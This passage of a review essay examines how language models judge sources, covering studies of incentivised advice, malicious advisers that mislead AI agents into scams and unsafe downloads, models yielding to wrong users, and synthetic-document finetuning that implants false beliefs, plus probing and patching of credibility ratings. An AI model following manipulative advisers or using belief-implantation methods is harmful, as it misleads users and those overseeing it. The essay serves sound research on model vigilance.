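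Wu and colleagues tested this with recommendations of a credit card, a drug and a house, each combining four speakers with four payments. For the credit card, the speaker was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, who would earn $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. The model rated the product, how much the speaker cared about the listener, and how much the payment would matter to the speaker. The researchers put the last two ratings into the rational account and correlated its predictions with the product ratings.

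The average correlation was 0.91 for GPT-4o, 0.88 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.79 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three smaller models scored between 0.29 and 0.61. The reasoning models did worse than the best ordinary ones: o1 scored 0.71 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.33. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when the advice was addressed to the model itself and −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received the advice. The researchers limited the reasoning models to 750 tokens (pieces of words), which may have cut some of their reasoning short.

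The high correlations are impressive, but the task made the motive hard to miss because each model rated all 16 combinations of speaker and payment in one conversation, and nothing else changed. A correlation also does not show whether the discounts were large enough, since a model that made every discount half the right size could still have a correlation of 1.

### Sponsored videos

Wu and colleagues also removed the brand names from 300 real sponsored segments in YouTube videos and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B to rate the product, the channel's concern for its viewers and the value of the deal to the channel. The correlations with the rational account fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. With instructions to consider the channel's intentions and incentives, they ranged from 0.03 to 0.31. The correlations were generally higher for short segments than for long ones, which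 suggests that other information in the text distracted the models.

This drop probably exaggerates how much worse the models did. In the credit card example, the payment ranged from nothing to $1,000, whereas every YouTube channel had a sponsor and the models had to guess what each deal was worth. The products also differed, so a model that sensibly rated one product higher because of its features would lower its score. The result still shows that success with stated payments is weak evidence of how a model handles ordinary persuasive text, where speakers seldom say what they stand to gain.

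*Beyond Skepticism*, by Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), appears to extend this work to teachers' motives. It reports that a prompt describing a teacher's aims and incentives raised the correlation with a rational account to 0.94. But its comparison figures for ten models on a language-tutoring task match, to three decimal places, those that Wu and colleagues reported for credit cards, drugs and houses. Different tasks would not produce identical figures, so this study should not count as independent evidence.

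### Advisers who want an agent to fail

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, as AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. The agents had to find a safe download among websites with viruses, pick the best deal from listings that included a scam, or choose the code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 acted as an adviser. It had the right answer and secret instructions either to help the agent or to mislead it.

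Without an adviser, the agents succeeded about 71% of the time on average. A helpful adviser raised this to 91%, and a malicious one lowered it to about 31%, which is 40.6 percentage points below the rate without an adviser. Agents that did well without advice did not always resist the malicious adviser. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points on the website tasks but only 10 on the code tasks. The figures for individual models are rough because there were only four website tasks and ten of every other kind.

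The agents could often tell good advice from bad when asked. Robinson and colleagues had them rate the advised action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). The average was −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. The researchers conclude that the agents failed because they trusted the adviser naively, not because they could not evaluate the advice. This is plausible, but the averages don't prove it, because the agents might have followed mainly the malicious advice they misjudged. To rule this out, the researchers would have to show that agents took actions they had rated as harmful.

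The researchers tried two remedies. One was a warning in the prompt that the advice might be helpful or manipulative. The other was a program, which they call a vigilance harness, that keeps the adviser's words away from the agent's own decision. It prompts the model in separate conversations for the action the adviser recommends, how good that action is, and what the model would do without advice. It then updates an estimate of the adviser's trustworthiness and compares this with the agent's own success rate. The figures below combine the average changes they report.

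| Remedy | Success with a malicious adviser | Success with a helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |

With the harness, the agents did almost as well with a malicious adviser as alone, but lost most of the benefit of a helpful one. This is because, on tasks with a single decision, the formula starts the adviser's trustworthiness at 0.5 and raises it to 0.5 + 0.25v² after good advice, where v is the value the model gives to the advised action. If the agent's own success rate is 0.7, it will switch to the adviser's choice only when v is above about 0.9. The harness protects the agent mainly by making it rely on itself, which is sensible when bad advice is harmful, but it does little to help the agent tell honest advisers from dishonest ones.

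### Users who are right and users who are wrong

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, separated these two abilities with signal detection theory. They picked questions that a model consistently answered correctly and others that it consistently answered incorrectly, then had a simulated user argue for a different answer. The user was therefore wrong about the first group and right about the second. Sensitivity depends on how often the model gave in to each:

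d′ = z(rate of giving in when the user is right) − z(rate of giving in when the user is wrong)

The function z converts a rate into a distance on the normal curve. A model that gave in to correct users 80% of the time and to incorrect users 20% of the time would have a d′ of 1.68, and a model that gave in equally often to both would have a d′ of 0.

Two GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models stayed below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave in at least 96% of the time whether the user was right or wrong. The correct and incorrect questions may have differed in difficulty, so these scores describe performance on these questions, not vigilance in general.

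In some conversations, the user named a textbook but did not quote it. This made five of the seven models more likely to give in and four of them worse at telling correct users from incorrect ones. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so knowing which books existed would have helped. Instructing models to change an answer only after checking it made just one of three, Llama, better at telling correct users from incorrect ones. When the user claimed authority, the instruction reduced how often Llama gave in to incorrect users from 97% to 11%, but it also reduced how often Llama accepted correct users' answers from 99% to 38%.

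The models were safer when they had a firm rule to follow. As customer-support agents, they were allowed to change an account's email address only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven never broke this rule, including some that had readily abandoned correct answers. These results concern pressure more than motive, because "manipulation" here means only that the user was wrong, and the models received no information about what the user wanted.

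### Admissions against interest

None of these experiments tests whether a model believes an admission more because it goes against the source's own interest. Guan's forecasters and Zhou and colleagues' peers have nothing to gain. Robinson and colleagues' malicious adviser has a hidden goal but never gives advice that works against it. Wu and colleagues come closest, but their speakers always recommend the option that might pay them. For the card and the drug, the lowest payment is $0, which removes the speaker's motive to recommend them but doesn't create a motive to recommend against them.

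Their rational account already predicts what should happen if a speaker advises against the product. With the invented numbers from the credit card example, it gives these results for a listener who starts at 50%:

| Speaker's bonus if the listener gets the card | Confidence that the card is good after a recommendation | Confidence after advice against it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 27% |
| Worth 4 units | 51% | 12% |

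The bonus makes a speaker's recommendation less convincing but a warning more convincing, because the speaker gives up money by warning the listener. A model could do well in Wu and colleagues' vignettes by learning to trust people less when they are paid more, but it would then wrongly discount a warning from the better-paid speaker. Similarly, a model that understands propaganda should trust a state broadcaster more when its report hurts the state, while a model that distrusts everything the broadcaster publishes would not. Wu and colleagues' design could test whether a model recognizes this reversal if some speakers advised against the product that earns them the bonus.

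## Experiments that label sources during training

All the experiments so far gave the model a claim in its context. A model takes in far more claims during training, when nobody asks it to judge them. If a label made a model absorb less from the labeled document, developers could leave propaganda in the training data and label it. The model would then learn what propaganda outlets say without believing it.

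### Two random tags

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea that a model can learn which sources to learn from in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, first released as a preprint in 2023. They took six questions about each of 4,000 famous people, such as when the person was born and what they did, and replaced every name with a random alias, so Cleopatra might become "xyz".

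The training text had two kinds of document. One was a question about an alias, with its answer ("what did xyz do? Queen"). The other was a definition, made up of a tag, an alias and the name of the person the alias stood for. The tags were random six-character strings, so they had no meaning for the model at the start.

In the first stage of training, the two tags represented two sources. Definitions with one tag always matched the answers elsewhere in the training text, while definitions with the other tag never did. For example, a definition with the second tag might identify "abc" as Socrates, while the answers about abc described someone who had lived in the UK. The definitions and answers were in separate documents, so the model had to connect them by itself.

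In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases for new people. All these definitions were correct, whichever tag they had, and there were no answers to check them against. When tested afterwards, the model, a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, did better on questions about aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. It had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so the difference was in how much it used them to answer questions.

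Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the model learned how much to learn from text with each tag, though the training wasn't designed to teach it that. They describe the differences as "small but significant", based on 20 repetitions with new tags and aliases. The differences were larger when they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias. The effect became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and was larger in bigger ones. They also found it in Llama 2 7B, in an image classifier and, weakly, in a small language model trained from scratch.

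The researchers included a third tag that the model first saw in the second stage. On the direct question about names, the model did better with this new tag than with the reliable one, which doesn't fit the study's title. The researchers can't explain this result, and the model did better with the reliable tag when they combined the two stages into one. So on that test, the two-stage experiment shows that the model learned to discount the unreliable tag, but not that it learned to trust the reliable one.

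### What counts as reliable

The researchers also varied how reliable the tags were. When both tags were right half the time, the model ignored them and relied on whether a definition fitted the answers. The tags mattered more as one became more reliable and the other less so. When one tag was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed that tag's false definitions more than the other tag's true ones.

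This is too much trust, because a careful reader would have rejected the false definitions. Each alias in the first stage came with five answered questions, and when the definition was false, all five answers were evidence that the alias referred to someone else.

"Reliable" also has a narrow meaning in this experiment. The model never had access to the truth about an alias, only to other training documents, so a tag counted as reliable if its definitions helped to predict those documents. A real outlet could earn that kind of trust by being accurate, or by belonging to a large network that repeats the same stories, because each site's articles would help to predict the others'. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could mislead a model in this way.

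### Three explanations

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' main explanation concerns gradients. A gradient is the direction in which training changes the model's parameters to make a piece of text more probable. If the gradient for "xyz is Cleopatra" points the same way as the gradient for "xyz was a queen", learning the first also teaches the second. The researchers measured this as follows:

alignment = average cosine similarity between the gradient of a definition and the gradients of its question-and-answer pairs

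Cosine similarity is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. After the first stage, the researchers calculated it for definitions that the model had not yet trained on. The similarity was higher when definitions had the reliable tag, so the first stage had already prepared the model to learn more from them.

It is less clear why the gradients align. Training in small batches is known to favour solutions in which gradients align, and the effect nearly disappeared when the researchers trained on almost all the data at once. But the model also got worse at everything else in that condition, so they don't consider the question settled.

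Another possibility is that the model stores definitions differently depending on their tag and learns to retrieve mainly the reliable ones. To check this, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell which tag an alias's definition had carried. The probe failed in the standard version of the experiment, so it is unlikely that the model recalls the tag while answering and uses it to decide whether to believe the definition. The model seems to discount unreliable claims when it learns them, and may not retain their source afterward.

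The third explanation is that the tags come to mean something like "this is true" and "this is false". Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this interpretation helpful but say they could not have used it to predict the results. When they replaced the random tags with the words "is" and "is not" and skipped the first stage, the model absorbed the "is" statements better on questions about names, but not on questions about facts such as the country where a person had lived. The gradient explanation doesn't require the model to understand the tags.

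### Training on documents that admit they are false

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that a plain warning in English mostly does not work, even though a random string can acquire this much influence. They used synthetic document finetuning, in which another model writes thousands of documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treat a false claim as true, and the model under study then trains on them. For each claim, they usually trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents and the same number of ordinary web pages.

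The 24 claims ranged from plausible to absurd. Some concerned recent events, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival tour. Others were subtle technical errors. The most egregious, such as a law of gravity with an inverse cube instead of an inverse square, contradicted basic knowledge. Without any warning, the training usually worked. For instance, a model that had learned to bake cakes at 450°F used that temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven.

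Slocum and colleagues then put a disclaimer at the top of every document, stating that it was synthetic and intended to make language models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts. Both versions reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. A more conspicuous warning, that the document was a fake from "Makebelievistan", was no more effective. Yet when prompted to judge whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily identified the disclaimer and the false contents.

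The same gap between verbal classification and behavioural use appears here during training. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model may not use its ability to judge documents while it trains on them, or that it may use it and absorb the claim anyway. The first explanation is easy to believe, because training rewards a model for predicting the next word of a document, and a model can do that for an article on baking at 450°F without judging whether the article is right.

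One instruction did work when the researchers turned the material into conversations. Each conversation began with a statement that the facts below were false and that the model must pretend they were true. After training on these conversations, the model did not believe the claims when the instruction was removed. Neither the format nor the instruction was enough alone. Ordinary disclaimers in conversations again reduced belief only in the egregious claims, and attaching the instruction to documents weakened belief but did not eliminate it.

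Slocum and colleagues suspect that the model learned the false claims as part of a role, separate from what it says when it is not playing one. They did not examine the model's internals to test this. A simpler explanation is that the instruction already specified both what to say and why, so training had little left to change. That explanation is incomplete, because the longer disclaimer also summarised the false story but did not stop the model from adopting the false claims. The instruction may have worked better because it gave the model a reason to produce the text, while the disclaimer only described the text as false.

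A label can also affect when a model mentions a claim without affecting whether the model believes it. In their standard recipe, Slocum and colleagues began every synthetic document with a short, meaningless marker and did not train the model to predict the marker. Together with the added web pages, this greatly reduced how often the model brought up the false claim in unrelated conversations, but the model still believed the claim about as strongly when the subject came up.

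### Credible names in the documents

*Believe It or Not* also reports direct evidence against the idea that models learn more from sources that look reliable. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite well-known, credible people and institutions, invented ones, or none. Belief in the false claims was the same in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain.

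The result counts against the view that ordinary training had already taught Llama to learn more from respected names, but the test was not sensitive. With 40,000 documents all repeating one claim, a small effect of credibility could easily go unnoticed. In a separate experiment, belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, so a repeat with about 2,000 would give the names more chance to affect belief. The original test also compared good sources only with unknown ones, never with a source that the model had already learned was bad.

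### Tags that state the fact

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used a tag that does almost the opposite of a warning. They wanted a single model that would believe any fact they put in its prompt, which would be useful for safety tests. Before each training document, they put a tag stating the false fact that the document assumed, and they trained the model to predict the document but not the tag. The tag is not a source label, because it states the claim rather than where the claim comes from, but the experiment shows how a label gains its effect on a model.

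During this training, the tag reliably predicted the text that followed. For example, a tag stating that Jupiter's Great Red Spot had vanished was followed by a document written to mourn the loss. After enough examples, the model wrote as if any statement in the tag were true, even one that wasn't in its training data. When a tag stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, Qwen3 8B calculated that the company would be 28 years old in 2023.

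Sutradhar and Roger counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the tag or prompt. On simple questions about unseen facts, the rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The original model followed the tag more than 9% of the time, but it nearly always said where the fact had come from. The training therefore made the model state a supplied claim as its own knowledge, whereas a model that handles sources well should attribute the claim to its source.

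Some of these results may not show belief. A larger model, Qwen3.6 27B, acted on the tagged fact about 90% of the time but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases, so it was mostly following the tag. Even the smaller model abandoned the fact under pressure more often than models trained on a single false fact, though it still held to the fact after two rebuttals in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Further training that penalised any mention of the tag raised this to 55%, but Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that such a penalty could teach a model not to mention the tag without changing what it believes.

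Sutradhar and Roger's method helps to explain why Slocum and colleagues' disclaimers failed. They included true facts in some of the tagged documents, because otherwise the tag would have become a sign that the text after it was false. They assumed that a label gets its meaning from the text it appears with in training.

Second, training on the tagged documents alone did not confine the false facts to prompts with the tag. In one comparison, models trained this way gave answers that fitted the false fact 56% of the time when the tag was absent. Sutradhar and Roger therefore added ordinary questions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, along with the original model's answers, to teach the model how to behave without the label. Slocum and colleagues trained on web pages as well as disclaimed documents, but they did not ensure that those pages gave the correct baking temperature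 or law of gravity, so little in the training taught the model that the claim held only under the disclaimer.

Labelled training may also do less harm to a model's general ability to tell real things from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether 24 invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. On average, the original model gave a 0.8% probability that they were real. This rose to 34.3% in models trained on one false fact without a tag, but only to 11.6% in the model trained with tags. The tags may not account for the whole difference, because that model was also trained on the ordinary questions.

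### Web addresses in pretraining

The experiments described so far adapted models that had already acquired most of their knowledge. Other researchers have added labels during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from the web. The obvious label is the page's address, which requires no extra labeling because most collections of web text already record it.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the source site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. They left the addresses out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 55.7% for a model trained without addresses. Training without addresses took 50% more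 data to reach 56.7%. A model trained with addresses to the end came to depend on them, and its average fell to 50.3% when it was tested without them.

Gao and colleagues then replaced each address with a random string, using the same string for the same site. The score was again 56.7%. They conclude that the label works by grouping documents and doesn't need to be meaningful.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared addresses with other labels in a similar experiment on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The labels were the full address of each page, a score from 0 to 5 for its educational quality, or a description of its topic and format. The table gives average test scores in percent when the model saw five solved examples before each question. The two studies used different data and different sets of tests, so only scores within a column are comparable.

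| Label on the training documents | Gao and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 46.7 |
| Web address | 56.7 | 47.8 |
| Random string for each site | 56.7 | not tested |
| Topic | 56.6 | 46.7 |
| Quality score | not tested | 46.6 |

Fan and colleagues found that only the address helped, and that its advantage shrank to 0.2 points without the solved examples. They also tried Gao and colleagues' exact procedure and found no benefit, possibly because the data, model and tests differed. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, though they argue that chance variation was small. Addresses probably help somewhat, but a one-point gain is not yet a dependable result.

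The quality score's failure is more interesting here because the score is the closest thing in these studies to a stated reliability rating. A classifier produced the score from the document's text, so it added little that the model couldn't get from the text itself. An address can add information by linking the page to other pages from the same site. Adding the quality score to the address cancelled the address's benefit, reducing the average to 46.1%.

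The random strings show that a model doesn't need to understand an address to benefit from it, but the model may still learn something about quality. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags were random too, and their model still learned which one to discount. If a random string always appeared before encyclopedia articles, a model could similarly learn to treat text that follows it as reliable. Gao and colleagues leave open whether the model learns to favour useful sites or just organises what it learns more neatly, without learning which groups are better.

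Real addresses affected the finished model's answers. On a test of common sense without solved examples, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 53.6% when the question followed the address of 4chan, and 60.9% when it followed that of Fact Monster, a trivia site. Made-up addresses, such as factquizmaster.com, also improved scores. No such site existed in the training data, so the model must have been reacting to the words in the name. The different scores for 4chan and Fact Monster may therefore not reflect knowledge of the two sites.

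Neither study tested whether a web address changes which claims a model treats as true. Both measured general ability, which could improve even if the model absorbed 4chan's false claims as readily as before. Researchers could test this directly by putting the same invented claim under the addresses of reliable and unreliable sites during pretraining, then asking the model about it with no address in the prompt.

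### Removing propaganda instead of labelling it

*TildeOpen LLM* describes a model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages. Its developers filtered propaganda out of the training data rather than depend on labels. After blocking the addresses of propaganda sites, they still found Russian text with strong pro-Russian and anti-Ukrainian messages, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

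Filtering avoids the problem Slocum and colleagues found, because a model can't learn a claim from a document it isn't trained on. But this second filter selected documents by subject, not by source or accuracy, so it must have removed honest Russian reporting on the war and articles that exposed propaganda along with the propaganda. The five benchmarks used to compare the base model with competing models cover grammar, reading comprehension, reasoning and exam knowledge, so they don't measure whether the filter made the model less likely to repeat false claims.

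The filter may also make a model worse at recognising familiar propaganda stories, because the model has been trained on little Russian writing about the war. A chatbot that uses this model to search the web will still retrieve articles about the war. Training on labelled documents could help the model recognise those stories, but present evidence suggests it might also lead the model to treat them as true.

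### What each label predicted

In these experiments, a meaningless tag changed what one model learned, while an explicit warning hardly affected another. Most of this apparent conflict disappears if a label's influence depends on what it helped the model predict during training rather than on its meaning.

| Label | What it predicted during training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random tag (Krasheninnikov and colleagues) | Whether other documents would agree with the definition | The model absorbed less under the unreliable tag |
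| Disclaimer (Slocum and colleagues) | Nothing about whether other documents would disagree | Little effect, except on egregious claims |
| Instruction to pretend, in conversations (Slocum and colleagues) | That the replies would follow a story known to be false | The model did not come to believe the claims |
| Tag stating a fact (Sutradhar and Roger) | What the document would take for granted | The model acted on whatever the tag stated |
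| Web address (Gao and colleagues) | What kind of text would follow | Slightly better test scores, and answers that varied with the address |

Llama's pretraining poses a problem for this account. The data surely included many warnings that something was false, often with the correct facts nearby, and Llama could explain what Slocum and colleagues' disclaimer meant. If a label's influence depends on what it predicted in training, pretraining should have given the disclaimer some effect. Perhaps it did, but the effect was too weak to matter against 40,000 repetitions. Or perhaps a model learns how to interpret a warning separately from how to learn from a document that has one. One experiment that would help to decide between these explanations is to train a model first on disclaimed claims that other documents contradict, as in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' first stage, and then on new disclaimed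 claims.

Even a label that worked this way would fall short of what "propaganda" requires. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave each tag a single level of reliability, so the most a model could learn was to discount everything under a tag equally, including admissions. A modified experiment could use a tag that is reliable about some attributes, such as birthplace, and unreliable about others, such as occupation. If the model later absorbed new birthplaces from that tag but not new occupations, it would have learned which kinds of claims to trust from that source.

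## Evidence from inside the model

Researchers often cannot tell from a model's answers whether it failed to recognise a source or failed to use the information it had learned about that source. When the model's weights are public, they can look for the difference in its internal activations.

### Probes, patching and steering

A language model converts each token of its input into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and revises these lists through a series of layers, often a few dozen. It computes the next token from the final list at the last position. Each position can take in information from earlier ones, so what the model has learned about a name at the top of a page can reach the position where its answer begins.

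To train a linear probe, a researcher collects one layer's activations for many texts from two groups, such as reliable and unreliable outlets, and looks for a weighted sum of the activations that separates the groups. If the same weighted sum also separates new texts, the layer contains information that distinguishes the groups.

Activation patching tests whether a particular activation causes a model to treat two sources differently. Suppose a model accepts a claim when it is attributed to Reuters but not when it is attributed to RT. The researcher records the activations from the Reuters prompt, then runs the RT prompt and replaces the activation at one layer and position with the recorded one. If the model now accepts the claim, that activation carried at least part of the difference. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cautions that the result depends on the choice of prompts,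 positions and measures, so patching shows that an activation contributed in one set-up but does not explain the whole process.

Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the activations while the model runs. A common choice is the average activation for texts with some property minus the average for texts without it. Researchers can also remove a direction to see what changes.

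A probe may detect information that has no effect on the model's answer. The activations almost certainly contain the source's name, because the model can repeat it on request. A probe can then learn which names go with good ratings, even if the model never connects the two. *Do You Trust Me?* (2026) found that probes could distinguish high-trust from low-trust stories in three models, but this doesn't show whether the difference would affect those models' behaviour. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for detecting the concept was not the best one for changing the model's behaviour.

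Steering can also change a model's judgements while hardly changing the replies it writes. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards treating conversations as high-stakes. On conversations unlike those used to find the steering direction, this moved the model's yes-or-no judgement by more than the normal difference between low-stakes and high-stakes conversations. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 10 for how strongly they showed this behaviour, and steering raised the average score only from 1.67 to 2.38.

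### A rating traced to the masthead

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, give the most detailed account so far of how an outlet's name becomes a rating inside a model. They studied vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and showed them screenshots of six articles on uncontroversial subjects, each under the mastheads of eight outlets. Their main model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They asked whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source and measured:

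credibility = log(probability of "yes" / probability of "no")

A score of 0 means the two answers are equally likely. The New York Times's score of +6.32 means "yes" is about 550 times as likely as "no", while the National Enquirer's score of −4.59 means "no" is about 100 times as likely as "yes". For the MBFC ratings in the table, 0 is the best and higher numbers are worse.

| Outlet | Model's score | MBFC factual rating |
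|---|---|---|
| New York Times | +6.32 | 1.4 |
| Reuters | +5.80 | 0.0 |
| The Guardian | +4.42 | 1.8 |
| BBC | +3.91 | 2.1 |
| Daily Mail | +1.48 | 7.1 |
| Daily Mirror | +1.06 | 6.0 |
| The Sun | −0.66 | 5.0 |
| National Enquirer | −4.59 | 8.0 |

The scores span 10.91 units, and their rank correlation with MBFC's ratings is 0.88. With only eight outlets, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00. Much of the agreement comes from putting the four reputable outlets above the four tabloids. A model that separated the two groups but ordered the outlets within each group at random would have an average correlation of 0.76. Qwen reversed MBFC's order for the Mail, the Mirror and the Sun.

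Liao and Cao say that only the masthead changed, but they also describe pairing the reputable outlets with a broadsheet layout and the others with a tabloid layout. Layout can explain only a small part of the range, because the two layouts differed by about one unit without a masthead. The ranking also held when the articles were translated into Chinese and Spanish, and logos alone produced a range of 7.08. Some logos, such as the BBC's, contain letters, so the model may still have read a name in them.

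A simple probe separated the reputable outlets from the tabloids perfectly at every layer. Its success at even the first layer suggests the probe may have been relying on the outlets' names. To check, Liao and Cao gave the outlets arbitrary labels and trained new probes to predict them. These probes averaged 64% accuracy, although only an outlet's identity could have revealed its label. Liao and Cao then trained a probe to predict the model's credibility score and tested it on an outlet left out of training. It worked best at layer 19 of 28, where it explained 79% of the variation in scores.

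For the patching experiment, they copied activations from a Daily Mail screenshot into a National Enquirer one with the same article and layout. They copied only the last position, one layer at a time, and measured:

transfer = (score after copying − Enquirer's score) / (Daily Mail's score − Enquirer's score)

Transfer was at most 0.05 up to layer 18, then rose to 0.37 at layer 19, 0.54 at layer 20 and 0.85 at layer 21. Given the scores in the table, a transfer of 0.85 would move the Enquirer from −4.59 to about +0.6, changing the answer from "no" to "yes". InternVL3-8B, a model from a different family, showed a similar rise at about the same relative depth.

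Liao and Cao conclude that the credibility judgement forms at layers 19 to 21. But they copied just the last position, where the answer begins, so their evidence supports only the claim that the outlet's influence reaches that position at those layers. The model could have retrieved the outlet's reputation earlier, at the masthead's position, and passed it on later. Patching there would test this.

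They also wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One cited named sources and public records, and the other used anonymous sources and sensational wording.

| | Well-sourced article | Poorly sourced article |
|---|---|---|
| Reputable outlet | +4.87 | +1.58 |
| Tabloid | −1.00 | −4.21 |

The outlet had about 1.8 times as much effect as the sourcing, even though the model detected the poor sourcing. When asked whether the article cited specific sources, the model gave answers that depended on the article and hardly at all on the outlet.

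Liao and Cao then steered the model with a direction associated with low credibility. The average score of poorly sourced articles from reputable outlets fell from +1.58 to −0.76. This cut the gap between reputable outlets and tabloids on such articles by 41%, from 5.79 to 3.44, while the model kept 75% of its sensitivity to sourcing. The same direction also lowered the scores of reputable outlets not used to find it, such as NPR and Al Jazeera, at 61% of its original strength.

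This is good evidence that the direction affects the rating, but the 41% reduction is less impressive than it sounds. The steering was applied only to screenshots with reputable names, so anything that made the model more likely to answer "no" would have narrowed the gap. Steering the model on an unrelated yes-or-no question would help show whether the direction is specific to credibility. A plain instruction to weigh only the evidence and ignore the outlet narrowed the gap more, by 89%.

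The bigger limitation is that the question is about the source. Relying mainly on the masthead is a reasonable way to answer it, because one badly sourced article does not make Reuters an unreliable source. The study therefore locates the model's rating of an outlet, not its use of the outlet's claims, and the two can differ, as the label experiments showed. Liao and Cao could examine use by repeating the patching while asking whether the event in the article happened.

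### Sound methods and impossible numbers

Pradhan and Goley measured use more directly, by having models estimate a quantity from conflicting reports. Each prompt was a workplace message thread in which four sources gave figures for customer retention, the return on advertising or the prevalence of a disease. In the key condition, one source disagreed with the others. That source gave a bare figure, described a plausible method, or added statistics that were either valid or impossible. One impossible statistic was a confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from 2,400 customers, which would require a sample in the millions. They measured how far the model moved towards this source:

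influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (source's figure − average of the other sources)

In one thread, the other sources put retention at about 82% and an analyst put it at 49%. A model that answered 55% would give the analyst an influence of 27/33, or 0.82.

Across six models, adding impossible statistics to a plausible method increased the source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones, even though a careful reader would have given the impossible ones no extra weight. The source's influence on Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 0.48 and 0.58.

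The models could often detect the problem when they reviewed the claim alone. They identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time, and five of the six identified an implausible correlation in the disease example at least 75% of the time. But none identified the impossible figure in the advertising example more than 23% of the time, so the models mostly lacked an ability they could have applied in that thread. The prompts also differed, because the models were asked for a statistical review of the lone claim but for an estimate in the thread. Still, failure to notice cannot explain everything, because in the retention threads Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the impossible statistic in its reasoning 29.4% of the time and still endorsed the source in about half of those cases.

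Pradhan and Goley then trained two kinds of probe on Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B. One distinguished appropriate methods from irrelevant technical jargon, and the other distinguished valid numbers from impossible ones. They trained each probe on one subject and tested it on another, so it couldn't succeed by memorising the words of a single example. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

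| What the probe distinguished | Where the claim appeared | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate methods from irrelevant jargon | In the thread | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Valid from impossible numbers | In the thread | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Valid from impossible numbers | Alone | 0.87 | 0.88 |

They conclude that the models represent the validity of numbers when a claim appears alone and that this signal collapses in the thread. The scores in the last row do not establish this, because the scoring counts a consistently wrong probe as a success. In both models, a probe trained on the disease example ranked every impossible retention claim as more valid than every valid one. Its raw score was 0, which the adjustment turned into 1. Without the adjustment, the averages would be about 0.40 for Qwen and 0.46 for OLMo, both below chance. The probes detected some difference between the two versions of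 a claim, perhaps as simple as the size of a number, but not a general sign of impossibility. The signal that disappeared in the thread may therefore not have represented validity.

The comparison between methods and numbers is also uneven, because the irrelevant jargon replaced the whole description of the method, while the impossible numbers sometimes changed only a couple of characters. Such small changes are much harder to detect from the end of a long prompt.

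The evidence that style affects the estimate is stronger. Pradhan and Goley added noise to the part of the message that presented the source's methods and statistics, then restored the original activations one layer at a time. In Qwen, restoring them in the earlier layers recovered much of the model's original estimate when the source stood alone, but very little when most other sources agreed with it. The results were nearly the same whether the numbers were valid or impossible.

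This experiment tests signs of quality in the content, not source labels. It also varied whether sources disclosed a conflict of interest, which is much closer to what "propaganda" implies, but the main probes compared methods and numbers. The results suggest that a propaganda outlet could gain influence by writing like an analyst, whatever a model has learned about the outlet.

### From a label to an answer

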